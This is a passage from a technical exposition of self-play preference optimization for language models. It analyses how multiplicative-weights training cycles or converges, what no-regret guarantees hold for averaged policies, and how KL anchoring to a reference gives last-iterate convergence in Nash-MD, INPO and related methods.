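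With finite steps, the term log Z_t works against convergence, but small steps keep it under control. Let q = 1 − π_t(c) be the probability of giving some other response. The margin of c against π_t is at most q/2 and no margin is larger than 1/2 in size, so the average squared margin is at most q/2. Since e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² for x between −1 and 1, log Z_t is at most η²q/2 when η ≤ 2. Therefore

log π_{t+1}(c) − log π_t(c) ≥ η · q · (m − η/2).

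If η is below 2m, c gains probability in every round. Since log π(c) cannot rise above zero, the gains have a finite sum, so q must go to zero. The bound on η is sufficient for this but not necessary. With larger steps, c can lose probability for a while, because another response may beat the current policy by more than c does. Once c is nearly certain, every other response becomes less likely relative to c at any step size.

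The argument holds even if the losing responses don't form a ranking. Suppose we add a fourth response to the three-response cycle, and it beats each of the others 60% of the time. The policy converges to response 4, even though the preferences within the cycle are stronger, with each of the first three responses beating the next 80% of the time.

The policy may still circle before it settles on a winner. Suppose response 4 starts with a probability of 1%, the other three are nearly equally common, and η = 0.1. Response 4 needs about 920 rounds to reach 99%. In the small-step approximation, the other three complete about one and a quarter loops among themselves before they die out. A developer who watched only the early rounds could mistake these loops for permanent cycling.

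The starting probability can matter more than the margin. A language model may easily give a long response a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At the same step size and margin, that response would need about 4,600 rounds to reach a probability of one half. In practice, training would never sample it, so the judge would never compare it with other responses. Convergence to the Condorcet winner assumes that every response is included in every round.

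The policy converges to a point mass, giving the same response to this prompt every time. The size of the winner's margin affects only how fast this happens, so a response that wins 51% of its comparisons ends up with all the probability, just as one that wins 90% does. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this collapse for a class of ranked preferences that includes Bradley–Terry. The limit has zero exploitability, so the loop succeeds completely by the measure we have been using, but this leaves open whether a model should drop an answer that 49% of judges prefer.

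If no two responses tie exactly, a minimax policy either always gives a Condorcet winner or mixes at least three responses. A policy that always gives one response can be minimax only if that response is a Condorcet winner. If a minimax policy mixed exactly two responses, each would have zero margin against the mixture, so the two would have to tie.

### The general theorems

With more than three responses, a constant KL divergence no longer confines the policy to a single curve. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) describes the motion in this case for two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player keeps a running total of every option's payoff and plays the policy that maximizes its expected total minus a convex penalty. An entropy penalty gives the replicator equation, while a squared penalty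 gives a different motion.

They prove that if some equilibrium gives every option positive probability, then in continuous time almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning that the policies return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The path may never repeat exactly.

The proof uses the running totals instead of the probabilities. Each player's totals change at rates that depend only on the opponent's policy, so a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. A conserved quantity, which for the entropy penalty is the KL divergence up to a constant, keeps the differences between totals bounded. A set that keeps its volume and stays within a bounded region must eventually overlap its earlier positions. Henri Poincaré proved a general theorem of this kind in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

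This theorem covers almost every starting pair of policies, but self-play always starts with two identical policies, and the theorem's exceptions can include all such pairs. A direct calculation shows that volume is constant in self-play too. With a single policy, the running totals s change at the rate AQ(s), where Q turns totals into probabilities. The rate at which volume expands is the sum over pairs of A(y,y′) · ∂Q(y′)/∂s(y). Swapping y and y′ leaves the derivative unchanged but changes the sign of A, so the terms cancel and the rate is zero.

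Mertikopoulos and colleagues also cover games in which every equilibrium leaves some options out. Those options lose their probability over time, and the players keep circling among the rest. The players converge to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that each player always chooses the same option. In a preference game without ties, this happens when there is a Condorcet winner. Replacing the KL penalty with another convex penalty on the same running totals changes the shape of the orbits but doesn't stop the circling. The players' averages still converge, because these methods achieve low regret, which constrains only averages.

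For discrete rounds, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the KL divergence from an equilibrium with full support never falls. The calculation above is the self-play case of their result. Earlier analyses had instead put an upper limit on how fast this divergence could grow. The players move away from such equilibria and toward the boundary, where some options have probability zero. The result extends to players with different step sizes or different penalties. If no equilibrium has full support, play first approaches the smallest set of options that contains all the equilibria, then moves away from the equilibria within that set.

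Cheung (2018) proves in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that any constant step size, however small, sends play to the boundary in games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Some researchers had expected the discrete-time rule to behave like its continuous-time limit. Zhong and colleagues simulated rock–paper–scissors and a simpler game, matching pennies, and saw self-play against the latest agent orbit the equilibrium without converging.

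Language-model training estimates win rates from sampled responses, but this sampling noise does not bring the latest policy to equilibrium either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyzes players who see only sampled moves and use fixed learning rates. Their average play comes close to equilibrium, but their current strategies still approach the boundary with probability 1. This result covers randomness in play, not the errors a neural network makes when it generalizes from one prompt to another.

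Play near the boundary can be erratic. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights doesn't stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. Its main theorem on this point excludes classical rock–paper–scissors, which has the same structure as the three-response cycle, so the argument from Jensen's inequality is safer for that game.

### What the preference graph predicts

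All these results take the preference matrix as given, but in practice a developer may know only which response in each pair tends to win. A preference graph records this with an arrow from the loser to the winner. Biggar and Shames (2023) show in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* how much the arrows alone determine.

Without ties, every preference graph has a unique smallest set S of responses that each beat every response outside it. This is called the Smith set. S contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all three responses in the three-response cycle. Biggar and Shames prove that the policies that give only responses in S form the unique attractor of the replicator equation. An attractor is a set that every nearby policy converges to and that contains no smaller such set. Every policy that starts with some probability on every response also converges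 to this one.

For a preference game, the main step is short. The total probability of S changes at the rate

Σ π(y) · A(y,y′) · π(y′), summed over y in S and y′ outside S.

The terms for pairs inside S cancel, because each margin appears once as a positive and once as a negative. Every remaining term is positive, because responses in S beat those outside. So the policy concentrates on S, and small errors in the estimated win rates don't change this as long as they don't reverse any majority.

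Within S, however, the minimax policy depends on the sizes of the margins as well as the directions of the arrows. Suppose the three-response cycle with a = 0.3 gains a fourth response, which loses to responses 2 and 3 by 0.1 each and beats response 1 by either 0.1 or 0.3. The arrows are the same in both cases, and S contains all four responses. If the fourth response beats response 1 by 0.1, the minimax policy is uniform over the first three responses. If it beats response 1 by 0.3, the minimax policy gives responses 1, 2 and 4 probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and gives response 3 zero probability.

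In the first version of the example, the attractor includes response 4 even though that response dies out in the long run. This is because a policy close to the three surviving responses can still move far from them before it returns. Whenever the policy gives mostly response 1, response 4 wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common again. A response that looks eliminated after one stretch of training may therefore return later.

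In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) study how far this extends to other games. They prove that, for a broad class of penalties, a stable set must include every option that improves on any option in it. If following the arrows can lead from any outcome to any other, no region smaller than the full set of policies attracts the policies around it, so the uniform policy in the three-response cycle cannot be an attractor. They also construct a three-player game in which the arrows point into a set but play drifts away from it. The result of Biggar and Shames still applies to a single model playing itself.

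The loop might also settle on one particular cycle whatever the starting policy. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) give a test for such stable cycles in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. The test assumes that each player always chooses the best reply to past play, and it follows the players once around a candidate cycle. One lap multiplies the running payoff totals by a fixed matrix. For the cycle to be stable, one eigenvalue of this matrix must dominate the others and exceed 1, and its eigenvector must follow the same cycle. They prove that exactly the same cycles are stable under the replicator equation. They also prove that a cycle is an attractor if no arrow leads out of it, which explains Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, in which two players end up repeating the same six outcomes.

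Preference games behave differently from Shapley's game because Shapley's game is not zero-sum. In a preference game whose minimax policy has full support, the replicator equation conserves the KL divergence from the minimax policy to the current one, so policies that start at different divergences never reach the same orbit. Biggar and Papadimitriou find this behavior in cycles of four outcomes, which they treat as a special case because such cycles are equivalent to zero-sum games. The starting model therefore determines how widely the policy swings, at least while the steps are small. A model that starts near the minimax policy circles close to it for a long time, while one that starts out strongly favoring one response keeps swinging between extremes.

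### Shrinking the steps

The outward spiral comes from finite steps, and lowering the step size over time slows it, since each round adds to the divergence by an amount proportional to η². But log Z_t is never negative at any step size, so no schedule brings the policy closer to a minimax policy with full support. Bailey and Piliouras include decreasing step sizes in their result.

The policy's behavior depends on how fast the steps shrink. The distance it travels around the loop depends on the sum of the step sizes, while its outward drift depends on the sum of their squares. We can work out this behavior under two common schedules for the three-response cycle with a = 0.3, using the linear approximation near the uniform policy.

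| Step size in round t | Loops in a million rounds | Growth in distance from the minimax policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | about 55 | about 24% |
| 1/t | less than half | about 2.5% |

With steps of 1/√t, the policy keeps circling and its distance grows very slowly but without limit. With steps of 1/t, the growth levels off, but the policy would need more than 10¹⁵ rounds to complete its first loop. If the steps shrink so fast that their sum is finite, the policy stops at a point that depends on where it started and how quickly the steps shrank.

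The 1/t schedule is the most misleading in practice. The policy changes less each round, so the training curve would look like convergence even though the policy is farther from the minimax policy than when it started. Small updates show only that the loop has slowed down, so a developer would have to measure exploitability itself. The last policy moves inward only if the update includes a term that pulls it there, and the simplest way to get one is to use a fixed reference policy.

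## What averaging over all rounds guarantees

When a policy circles the minimax policy, its deviations in opposite directions can cancel, so its average over all rounds can be close to the minimax policy even when the policy isn't close in any single round. The best-known guarantee for self-play formalizes this for every preference matrix, with or without a Condorcet winner, but it covers only the average iterate.

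### From regret to exploitability

Regret measures how much more a player would have won by using the best single option in every round. In self-play the opponent in round t is π_t, so a player who always answered y would have won a share P(y ≻ π_t) of that round's comparisons. The policy π_t wins exactly half, because it plays against itself. After T rounds the regret is therefore

Reg(T) = max over y of Σ P(y ≻ π_t) − T/2, summed over the rounds.

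Let π̄ be the average iterate. Its responses are equally likely to come from each of the T policies, so P(y ≻ π̄) is the average of the T win rates P(y ≻ π_t). Dividing the regret by T gives

Reg(T)/T = max over y of P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 = exploitability(π̄).

So if regret grows more slowly than T, the exploitability of the average goes to zero. Algorithms whose regret grows this slowly are called "no-regret". In the earlier example of three versions that always give responses 1, 3 and 2, each response would have won 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5 comparisons over the three rounds. That equals T/2, so the regret is zero, as is the exploitability of the three versions' average.

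The textbook argument uses two players, each with its own algorithm. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of it, in which the duality gap of the average strategies equals the players' summed regrets divided by T. Swamy and colleagues showed that a preference game needs only one player, because two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same policy face the same losses and so make the same update in every round.

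### How many rounds it takes

For multiplicative weights, a bound on regret follows from the logarithm of the update. Adding it up over T rounds gives, for any response y,

log π_{T+1}(y) − log π_1(y) = η · Σ (Aπ_t)(y) − Σ log Z_t.

The left side is at most log(1/π_1(y)), because no log-probability exceeds zero. On the right, Z_t is the average of exp(η · margin) over responses drawn from π_t. Those margins average to zero and lie in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, gives log Z_t ≤ η²/8. Hence

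Σ (Aπ_t)(y) ≤ log(1/π_1(y))/η + ηT/8.

If π_1 is uniform over K responses, the first numerator is log K for every y. The best step size is then η = √(8 log K / T), and dividing by T leaves

exploitability(π̄) ≤ √(log K / 2T).

The same log Z_t measures how far the latest policy drifts outward in a round. The averaged guarantee holds even though this drift continues, because the guarantee allows for a drift of η²/8 per round.

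| Responses K | Rounds for exploitability 0.1 | Rounds for exploitability 0.01 | Bound after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 55 | about 5,500 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | about 690 | about 69,000 | 1.5 |

After three rounds, the usual length of a language-model experiment, the bound is useless. In the three-response cycle it is 0.43, but no policy there can have an exploitability above 0.3. The maximum in any preference game is 0.5, and with a million responses the bound takes 28 rounds to fall below that.

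To reach exploitability ε in the number of rounds above, the step size η has to be 4ε, or 0.04 for a target of 0.01. With a larger fixed η, more rounds shrink the first term of the bound but not the η/8 term, so at η = 1 the bound never falls below 0.125.

These are worst-case numbers, and the average converges faster in the three-response cycle. From the starting policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 0.1, the probabilities stay well above zero for the first thousand rounds, so the left side of the summed equation stays near or below 1. We calculate that the average policy reaches exploitability 0.01 within about 1,100 rounds, while the latest policy is farther from equilibrium than when it started.

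Other no-regret algorithms have better rates. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest win rates twice as a forecast of the next ones, has an average whose error falls as 1/T. With step size 1/2, Cai, Luo and colleagues derive a two-player bound of 4 log K / T, so about 440 rounds guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 with three responses, and about 5,500 with a million. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves that each player's regret under this algorithm stays below a constant however long play lasts, even when the game is not zero-sum, but the proof doesn't give the constant's size. The older bound is more useful for preference games because it is explicit and identical players have identical regrets anyway.

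### Starting from a trained model

Counting responses makes little sense for a language model, which can write vastly more than a million of them and gives almost all of them negligible probability. But the derivation works for any initial policy π_1, not just a uniform one, if log K is replaced by log(1/π_1(y)), where y is the response that does best against the average. Reaching an exploitability of 0.01 then takes about 35,000 rounds if the initial model produces y once in a thousand samples, and about 230,000 if y is a long text with probability 10⁻²⁰.

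Opponents that mix responses fare differently. Averaging the summed equation over responses drawn from a policy π gives, with a suitable η,

P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ √(KL(π‖π_1) / 2T).

An inequality in the analysis by Munos and colleagues gives the same result, but with a bound four times as large. The result means that the average is hard to beat for any opponent close to the initial model. For example, if η is set for a divergence of 1, no policy within that divergence from π_1 wins more than 51% of its comparisons with the average after 5,000 rounds. A more distant opponent may win more.

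Putting the minimax policy π* in place of π replaces log K with KL(π*‖π_1), but the resulting inequality limits only how often π* beats the average. It does not bound exploitability, which depends on the strongest opponent. In the three-response cycle, π* ties with every opponent, so the inequality holds before any training and gives no information about the average's exploitability.

With a Condorcet winner c the substitution does work, at a price. If c beats every other response by a margin of at least m, its margin against π̄ is at least m times the probability that π̄ gives something else. No opponent's margin against π̄ exceeds half that probability. Together these give

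exploitability(π̄) ≤ (1/2m) · √(KL(π*‖π_1) / 2T),

where KL(π*‖π_1) is log(1/π_1(c)). So a starting model that already gives the best answer fairly often does speed up the guarantee, but mainly in games where the latest policy would have converged without averaging.

### The theorems behind SPO and SPPO

For SPO, Swamy and colleagues prove that when any no-regret algorithm is run against its own latest policy, the average of the T policies is a minimax winner up to an error of 2Reg(T)/T. They measure preferences from −1 to 1, so their regret is twice the one defined above. On their scale, the one-policy identity puts the best opponent's expected score against the average policy at exactly Reg(T)/T. Their bound is twice that, which is what adding two players' regrets would give. They extend the result to algorithms that see only individual comparisons, and they prove a faster rate when a reward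 function explains the preferences.

The practical version of SPO keeps only the latest policy, so getting the policy in the theorem requires saving the earlier ones too.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for SPPO in their Theorem 4.1. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the exact multiplicative weights update and that training finds it in every round. Under these assumptions, if η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the uniform mixture of π_1, …, π_T is of order 1/√T. SPPO never forms this mixture and instead outputs the newest network, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

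The experiments also differ from the theorem in step size. For three rounds and a million responses, the best step size for the bound is about 6, far below the 1,000 that Wu and colleagues used. At η = 1,000 the term η/8 is 125, so the bound would guarantee nothing after any number of rounds. The effective step is smaller because training stops early, but its size is unknown. So Theorem 4.1 cannot explain why a model from SPPO's third round works well.

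### Playing against the whole history

Another old method, fictitious play, makes each new policy the best reply to the uniform mixture of all earlier policies instead of the latest one alone. A policy trained this way can't win by exploiting a weakness that only its immediate predecessor had. George Brown proposed the method in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that it converges.

In the three-response cycle, suppose the first policy always gives response 1, and ties leave the policy unchanged. Fictitious play then gives response 1 for one round, response 3 for three, response 2 for six, response 1 for nine and response 3 for twelve. After these 31 rounds, the mixture's exploitability is about 0.05, and it keeps falling roughly as 0.25/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Each individual policy always gives a single response and has exploitability 0.3. Training against the mixture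 of all past versions therefore produces a good mixture, but it does not make the newest version a good policy.

As noted earlier, multiplicative weights with a very large η behaves in nearly the same way, so the two methods share this limitation.

When training a language model, the method needs earlier versions of the model as opponents in every round. Munos and colleagues think storing and sampling from many policies takes too much memory and computation. They give this as one reason for their own algorithm, which doesn't need old policies. Less is needed if training reuses the same prompts, since a developer can then store the old versions' responses as text and compare new responses with randomly chosen stored ones. New prompts would require running the old models. Either way, the developer has to train a best reply nearly to completion in each round, and the guarantee still applies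 to the mixture of versions.

### What it means to average language models

The regret argument uses the fact that the average's win rate against any opponent is the mean of the individual versions' win rates. This is true if a randomly chosen version writes the whole response, but it is generally false for the other operations that people call averaging.

If one version always answers "Yes, always" and another always answers "No, never", an equal mixture of the two gives each answer half the time. Averaging their next-token probabilities with equal weights at every word would also sometimes produce "Yes, never". The average reproduces the mixture only if the weights depend on the text so far. After "Yes", all the weight must go to the first version, because the second could not have written that word.

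Averaging log-probabilities can be much worse than averaging probabilities. Suppose one version gives response 1 two thirds of the time and response 2 otherwise, while another gives response 3 two thirds of the time and response 2 otherwise. Their equal mixture is uniform, which is the minimax policy for the three-response cycle. Averaging their log-probabilities instead gives zero probability to any response that either version never gives, so after normalization the resulting policy always gives response 2 and has exploitability 0.3.

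The same example applies to averaged weights in the simplest kind of model, which has one weight per response and turns the weights into probabilities with a softmax. Averaging those weights is the same as averaging log-probabilities. (Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, but they can be arbitrarily small.) In a deep network, the relation is less direct. When the versions are close together, all these averages nearly agree, which is the reason for treating averaged weights as an approximation.

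Swamy and colleagues point out that we can always collapse a mixture of policies into one policy with the same response probabilities, so nobody needs to maintain a distribution over policies. This holds in their setting because they assume the set of policies is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The set of policies that a network of fixed size can represent may not be convex.

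#### Storing the versions

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing the 5,500 versions needed for a guarantee of 0.01 with three responses would take 88 terabytes, and storing the 69,000 needed with a million responses would take about 1.1 petabytes.

A few checkpoints might be enough. In the three-response cycle with small steps, three checkpoints a third of a loop apart are rotations of one another, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and their mixture is exactly uniform. But it is hard to know how long a loop takes, because that depends on the margins, which differ between prompts. Three checkpoints that balance each other on one prompt may all be on the same side of the loop on another.

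#### Distilling the mixture

A developer could also train one new network to imitate the mixture. The training data may already exist, because every round of self-play samples responses from π_t for the judge to compare. If each round contributes equally and the losing responses are included, the full collection is a sample from the average iterate. The ideal result of ordinary supervised training on this collection is the mixture. When every round uses new prompts, each prompt has responses from only one version, but if the developer assigned prompts to rounds at random, the prompt doesn't indicate which version responded, and the network should still learn the mixture.

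The mixture's guarantee carries over to its imitation with some loss. Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on differences in probability, so exploitability rises by at most √(KL(π̄‖π̂)/2), where KL(π̄‖π̂) is the divergence from the mixture π̄ to the imitation π̂. To guarantee an increase below 0.01, the divergence has to stay below 0.0002 over the entire response, which is an average of one millionth per token for a 200-token response. An imitation that misses this standard may still be fine, but we'd have to measure its exploitability rather than deduce it.

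#### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues approximate the mixture during training with Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a model whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the trained model's weights so far. This requires keeping two models in memory rather than thousands. The printed formula for the average uses the initial weights instead of the previous average. This is apparently a misprint, since the text describes an average of past values.

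The paper calls this model a first-order approximation of the mixture of past policies, with no guarantee that the two match. The method is based on fictitious play but differs in two further respects. The new policy takes a gradient step instead of training to a best reply, and recent versions get more weight than old ones. The paper tests decay rates of 0.999 and 0.9995, which correspond to memories of about 1,000 and 2,000 updates.

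Even if averaging weights were exact, an average with limited memory would keep some of the cycling. Suppose ordinary self-play circles near the uniform policy. An exponential moving average of its response probabilities still swings with about 16% of the original amplitude if its memory is as long as one loop, and with more than half if its memory is a quarter of a loop. A uniform average over all rounds counts every round equally, so its swings can keep shrinking as rounds accumulate, which is one reason the theorems use it.

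### Deploying one version from the run

Suppose a developer wants a single network, which can come from any point in the run. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees for this case. A random-iterate guarantee limits the expected duality gap of a version chosen uniformly at random, and a best-iterate guarantee limits the smallest gap among all versions. Last-iterate convergence implies a random-iterate guarantee at some rate, and a random-iterate guarantee implies a best-iterate one.

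The average iterate draws a new version for every response, while a random iterate is one version drawn once and used for all of them. An opponent can therefore be chosen to beat that one version, instead of having to do well against the whole mixture. In the example with responses 1, 3 and 2, even the best version is as exploitable as any policy in that game can be.

Plain multiplicative weights fails by both standards in the three-response cycle. On the closed curve through (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), exploitability varies between about 0.04 and 0.09. Later loops are wider because the policy drifts outward, so even testing every checkpoint of an endless run would only find a policy with exploitability near 0.04.

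The optimistic update is a harder case, because its latest policy does converge in every zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium. The speed depends on the game, however, and Cai, Farina and colleagues ask what holds uniformly, for all games at once. They study games with two options per player in which the equilibrium gives one option a small probability δ. They find three different answers for the same algorithm:

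- For the last iterate there is no uniform rate, as earlier work had shown. However long the run, some game still has a large gap at the end of it.
- For a random iterate, the expected gap can be as large as a constant divided by log T. The play in these games includes a stretch of about 1/δ consecutive rounds with a large gap, and the stretch begins early enough to make up a substantial share of the run.
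- For the best iterate, the gap falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6), up to a constant, when both players' equilibrium strategies use both options.

The proof of the last result combines two estimates. Early in the run, some version reaches a gap of about δ. Over the whole run, the average gap is at most about T^(−1/4)·δ^(−1/2). If δ is below T^(−1/6), the early version already meets the T^(−1/6) bound, and if δ is larger, the average gap is at most about T^(−1/6). Before this result, researchers usually derived best-iterate rates from random-iterate ones, but that method doesn't work here.

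It is uncertain how much of this applies to preference training. A preference game with two responses has a Condorcet winner or a tie, so the games in the theorem are not preference games. The best-iterate rate for larger games remains an open question. Finding the best version is also difficult in practice, because a developer must search for each version's strongest opponent to estimate its exploitability. Win rates against a few other checkpoints give only a lower bound on exploitability.

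### Turning the average into the last policy

The A2L reduction, also from Cai, Luo and colleagues, converts an algorithm whose average converges into one whose last iterate converges. It runs the original algorithm in the background but always plays the running average π̄_t of the background policies. The background algorithm needs the win rates P(y ≻ π_t), and the players observe only P(y ≻ π̄_t). Since win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities, they can recover what is missing:

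P(y ≻ π_t) = t · P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) · P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

The background algorithm therefore receives the same information it would have received on its own, and the policy played is always the average of that algorithm's policies so far. The reduction, applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, gives a last-iterate error of order log K / T after T rounds, for any T, so the number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

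That rate requires exact win rates for every possible response. With sampled comparisons, the subtraction multiplies any error in the observed win rates by about t. To control this, the version for sampled feedback repeats step t for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴, and its error falls only as T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 would take ten billion rounds for each possible response. Earlier methods for this type of feedback had slower rates of T^(−1/6) in expectation and T^(−1/8) with high probability.

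The reduction is meant to let separate players reach equilibrium when each sees only its own payoffs. Preference training doesn't have this problem, because a developer who trains one model against itself can sample π_t directly, without having to recover it, and can compute π̄_t at any time. But the developer has no efficient way to represent π̄_t as a network, which A2L requires in every round. Cai, Luo and colleagues list the need for a running average as a limitation compared with methods whose updates converge without one.

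## Anchoring to a fixed reference policy

A fixed reference policy can make the latest policy converge without a running average. The reference is usually the model from which training started, and a KL penalty pulls the policy toward it in every round. If the training steps are small enough relative to this pull, the policy stops spiraling outward and converges to the equilibrium of the game modified by the penalty. That equilibrium depends on both the reference and the judge's preferences.

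### The regularized game

Let π_ref be the fixed reference and τ the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues subtract the penalty from each player's side of the game:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium, which we write π*_τ. Existence follows from a minimax theorem for games of this shape. Uniqueness takes only a few lines. No policy beats an equilibrium once the penalties count, so for every π

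P(π ≻ π*_τ) − 1/2 ≤ τ · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref)].

Suppose π′ were a second equilibrium. The inequality would then hold for π′ against π*_τ and for π*_τ against π′. The two left sides add up to zero, and so do the two right sides, so both inequalities must be equalities. That would make π′ as good a reply to π*_τ as π*_τ itself. But an objective with a KL penalty has only one maximizer, so π′ = π*_τ.

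To see the inward pull, take small steps again. Each log-probability now changes at the rate (Aπ)(y) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant shared by all responses. At the equilibrium these rates are zero, so we can subtract them and get

d/dt KL(π*_τ ‖ π) = (π − π*_τ) · A(π − π*_τ) − τ · [KL(π ‖ π*_τ) + KL(π*_τ ‖ π)].

The first term drives the circling but doesn't change the divergence, because A(y,y′) = −A(y′,y) makes it zero. The second term is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the divergence shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt). Without the penalty, the divergence would stay constant.

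### Nash-MD

Real rounds have finite steps, and these push outward. Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, handles this by mixing the latest policy with the reference before each update:

π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

The update then uses this geometric mixture as both opponent and reference:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

The convergence proof shows why the opponent is the mixture and not π_t. Let D_t = KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t). Mixing brings the policy closer to the equilibrium, apart from a correction:

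KL(π*_τ ‖ π̃_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + ητ · [KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̃_t ‖ π_ref)].

The update adds

D_{t+1} ≤ KL(π*_τ ‖ π̃_t) + η · [1/2 − P(π*_τ ≻ π̃_t)] + 2η².

The two bracketed terms together equal η · [1/2 − P_τ(π*_τ ≻ π̃_t)], which is never positive because π*_τ doesn't lose the regularized game. They combine this neatly only because the same policy π̃_t appears in both. What remains is

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + 2η².

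With step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), this gives their Theorem 1:

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The guarantee covers the last policy, needs no stored versions, and doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how rare they are. The constants are much less encouraging. With τ = 0.1, the bound is 200 nats after three rounds and reaches 0.1 nats after about 8,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.)

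Putting π_ref into the equilibrium inequality shows that the reference is never more than 1/(2τ), or 5 nats, from the equilibrium. The untrained model therefore has a better guarantee than Theorem 1 provides for the trained model during the first 158 rounds. Even 0.1 nats is a loose standard, since by Pinsker's inequality it allows exploitability up to 0.22 above that of the equilibrium.

The bound is loose partly because of the proof. If we use Hoeffding's lemma to replace the term 2η² with η²/8, as we did for the average iterate, the bound becomes 16 times smaller. It is then 12.5 nats after three rounds and falls to 0.1 nats after about 500.

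The shrinking steps are necessary for exact convergence. With a constant step, Nash-MD settles at a policy that is a best regularized reply to its own mixture π̃, and this policy is generally not π*_τ. In the three-response cycle with a = 0.3, τ = 0.1 and reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the regularized equilibrium is (0.410, 0.253, 0.337), but Nash-MD with η = 1 settles at (0.408, 0.242, 0.349). The error is small here and disappears as η goes to zero.

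Sampling from the mixture is also difficult because its normalizing constant is a sum over all complete responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities at each step, which gives a different distribution over complete responses.

### Mirror descent on the regularized game

INPO avoids the sampling problem by using π_t as the opponent and the mixture π̃_t only as the reference. This is ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game. Munos and colleagues note that MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations published by Shani and colleagues in 2024, has the same update. MTPO's last policy also converges, but its proven speed depends on the inverse of the smallest nonzero probability in the reference, so the guarantee has no practical use for a model that gives some texts a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

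Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for INPO without that dependence. They use the same step sizes as Nash-MD and obtain

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), with C = max(Bτ, 1).

Here B is an assumed limit on how far any response's log-probability moves from its value under the reference. Exact updates satisfy this assumption. Each round multiplies the existing shift in a log-ratio by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so a run that starts at the reference never shifts any log-ratio by more than 1/τ. B is therefore at most 1/τ, and C = 1. The assumption matters only when training fits the update imperfectly. With C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 800 nats after three rounds, four times the Nash-MD bound.

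Both bounds suggest that convergence takes thousands of rounds, but a constant step does much better. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues proposed for two-player games, is known for a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every round. It keeps the KL penalty exact where INPO uses a linear approximation. Solving for its next policy gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

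This is INPO's update with η/(1 + ητ) in place of η, so for constant steps the two methods produce the same policies.

We can derive a linear rate for this update directly. Subtracting the equilibrium's log-probabilities from those of the update, multiplying by π_{t+1} − π*_τ and summing over responses gives

D_{t+1} = (1 − ητ) · D_t − (1 − ητ) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − ητ · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*_τ) + η · (π_{t+1} − π*_τ) · A(π_t − π_{t+1}).

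Only the last term can push the policy outward. If m is the largest margin in A, that term is at most ηm times the product of two distances between policies, and Pinsker's inequality shows that the two negative KL terms outweigh it whenever η ≤ τ/(m² + τ²). In that case

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t.

No margin exceeds 1/2, so for τ = 0.1 a step of 0.38 is safe for every preference matrix, and the divergence falls by at least 3.8% a round. If the policy starts at the reference, which is at most 5 nats from the equilibrium, it is within 0.1 nats of the equilibrium after about 100 rounds. Its exploitability is within 0.01 of the equilibrium value after about 260 rounds. Under Theorem 1, the same guarantee would take about four million rounds.

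These figures still assume exact win rates and a perfect fit, and they far exceed the three rounds of a typical experiment. But they suggest that the slow convergence rates in the Nash-MD and INPO papers come more from their step sizes and loose proofs than from the problem itself.

### How large a step the anchor can control

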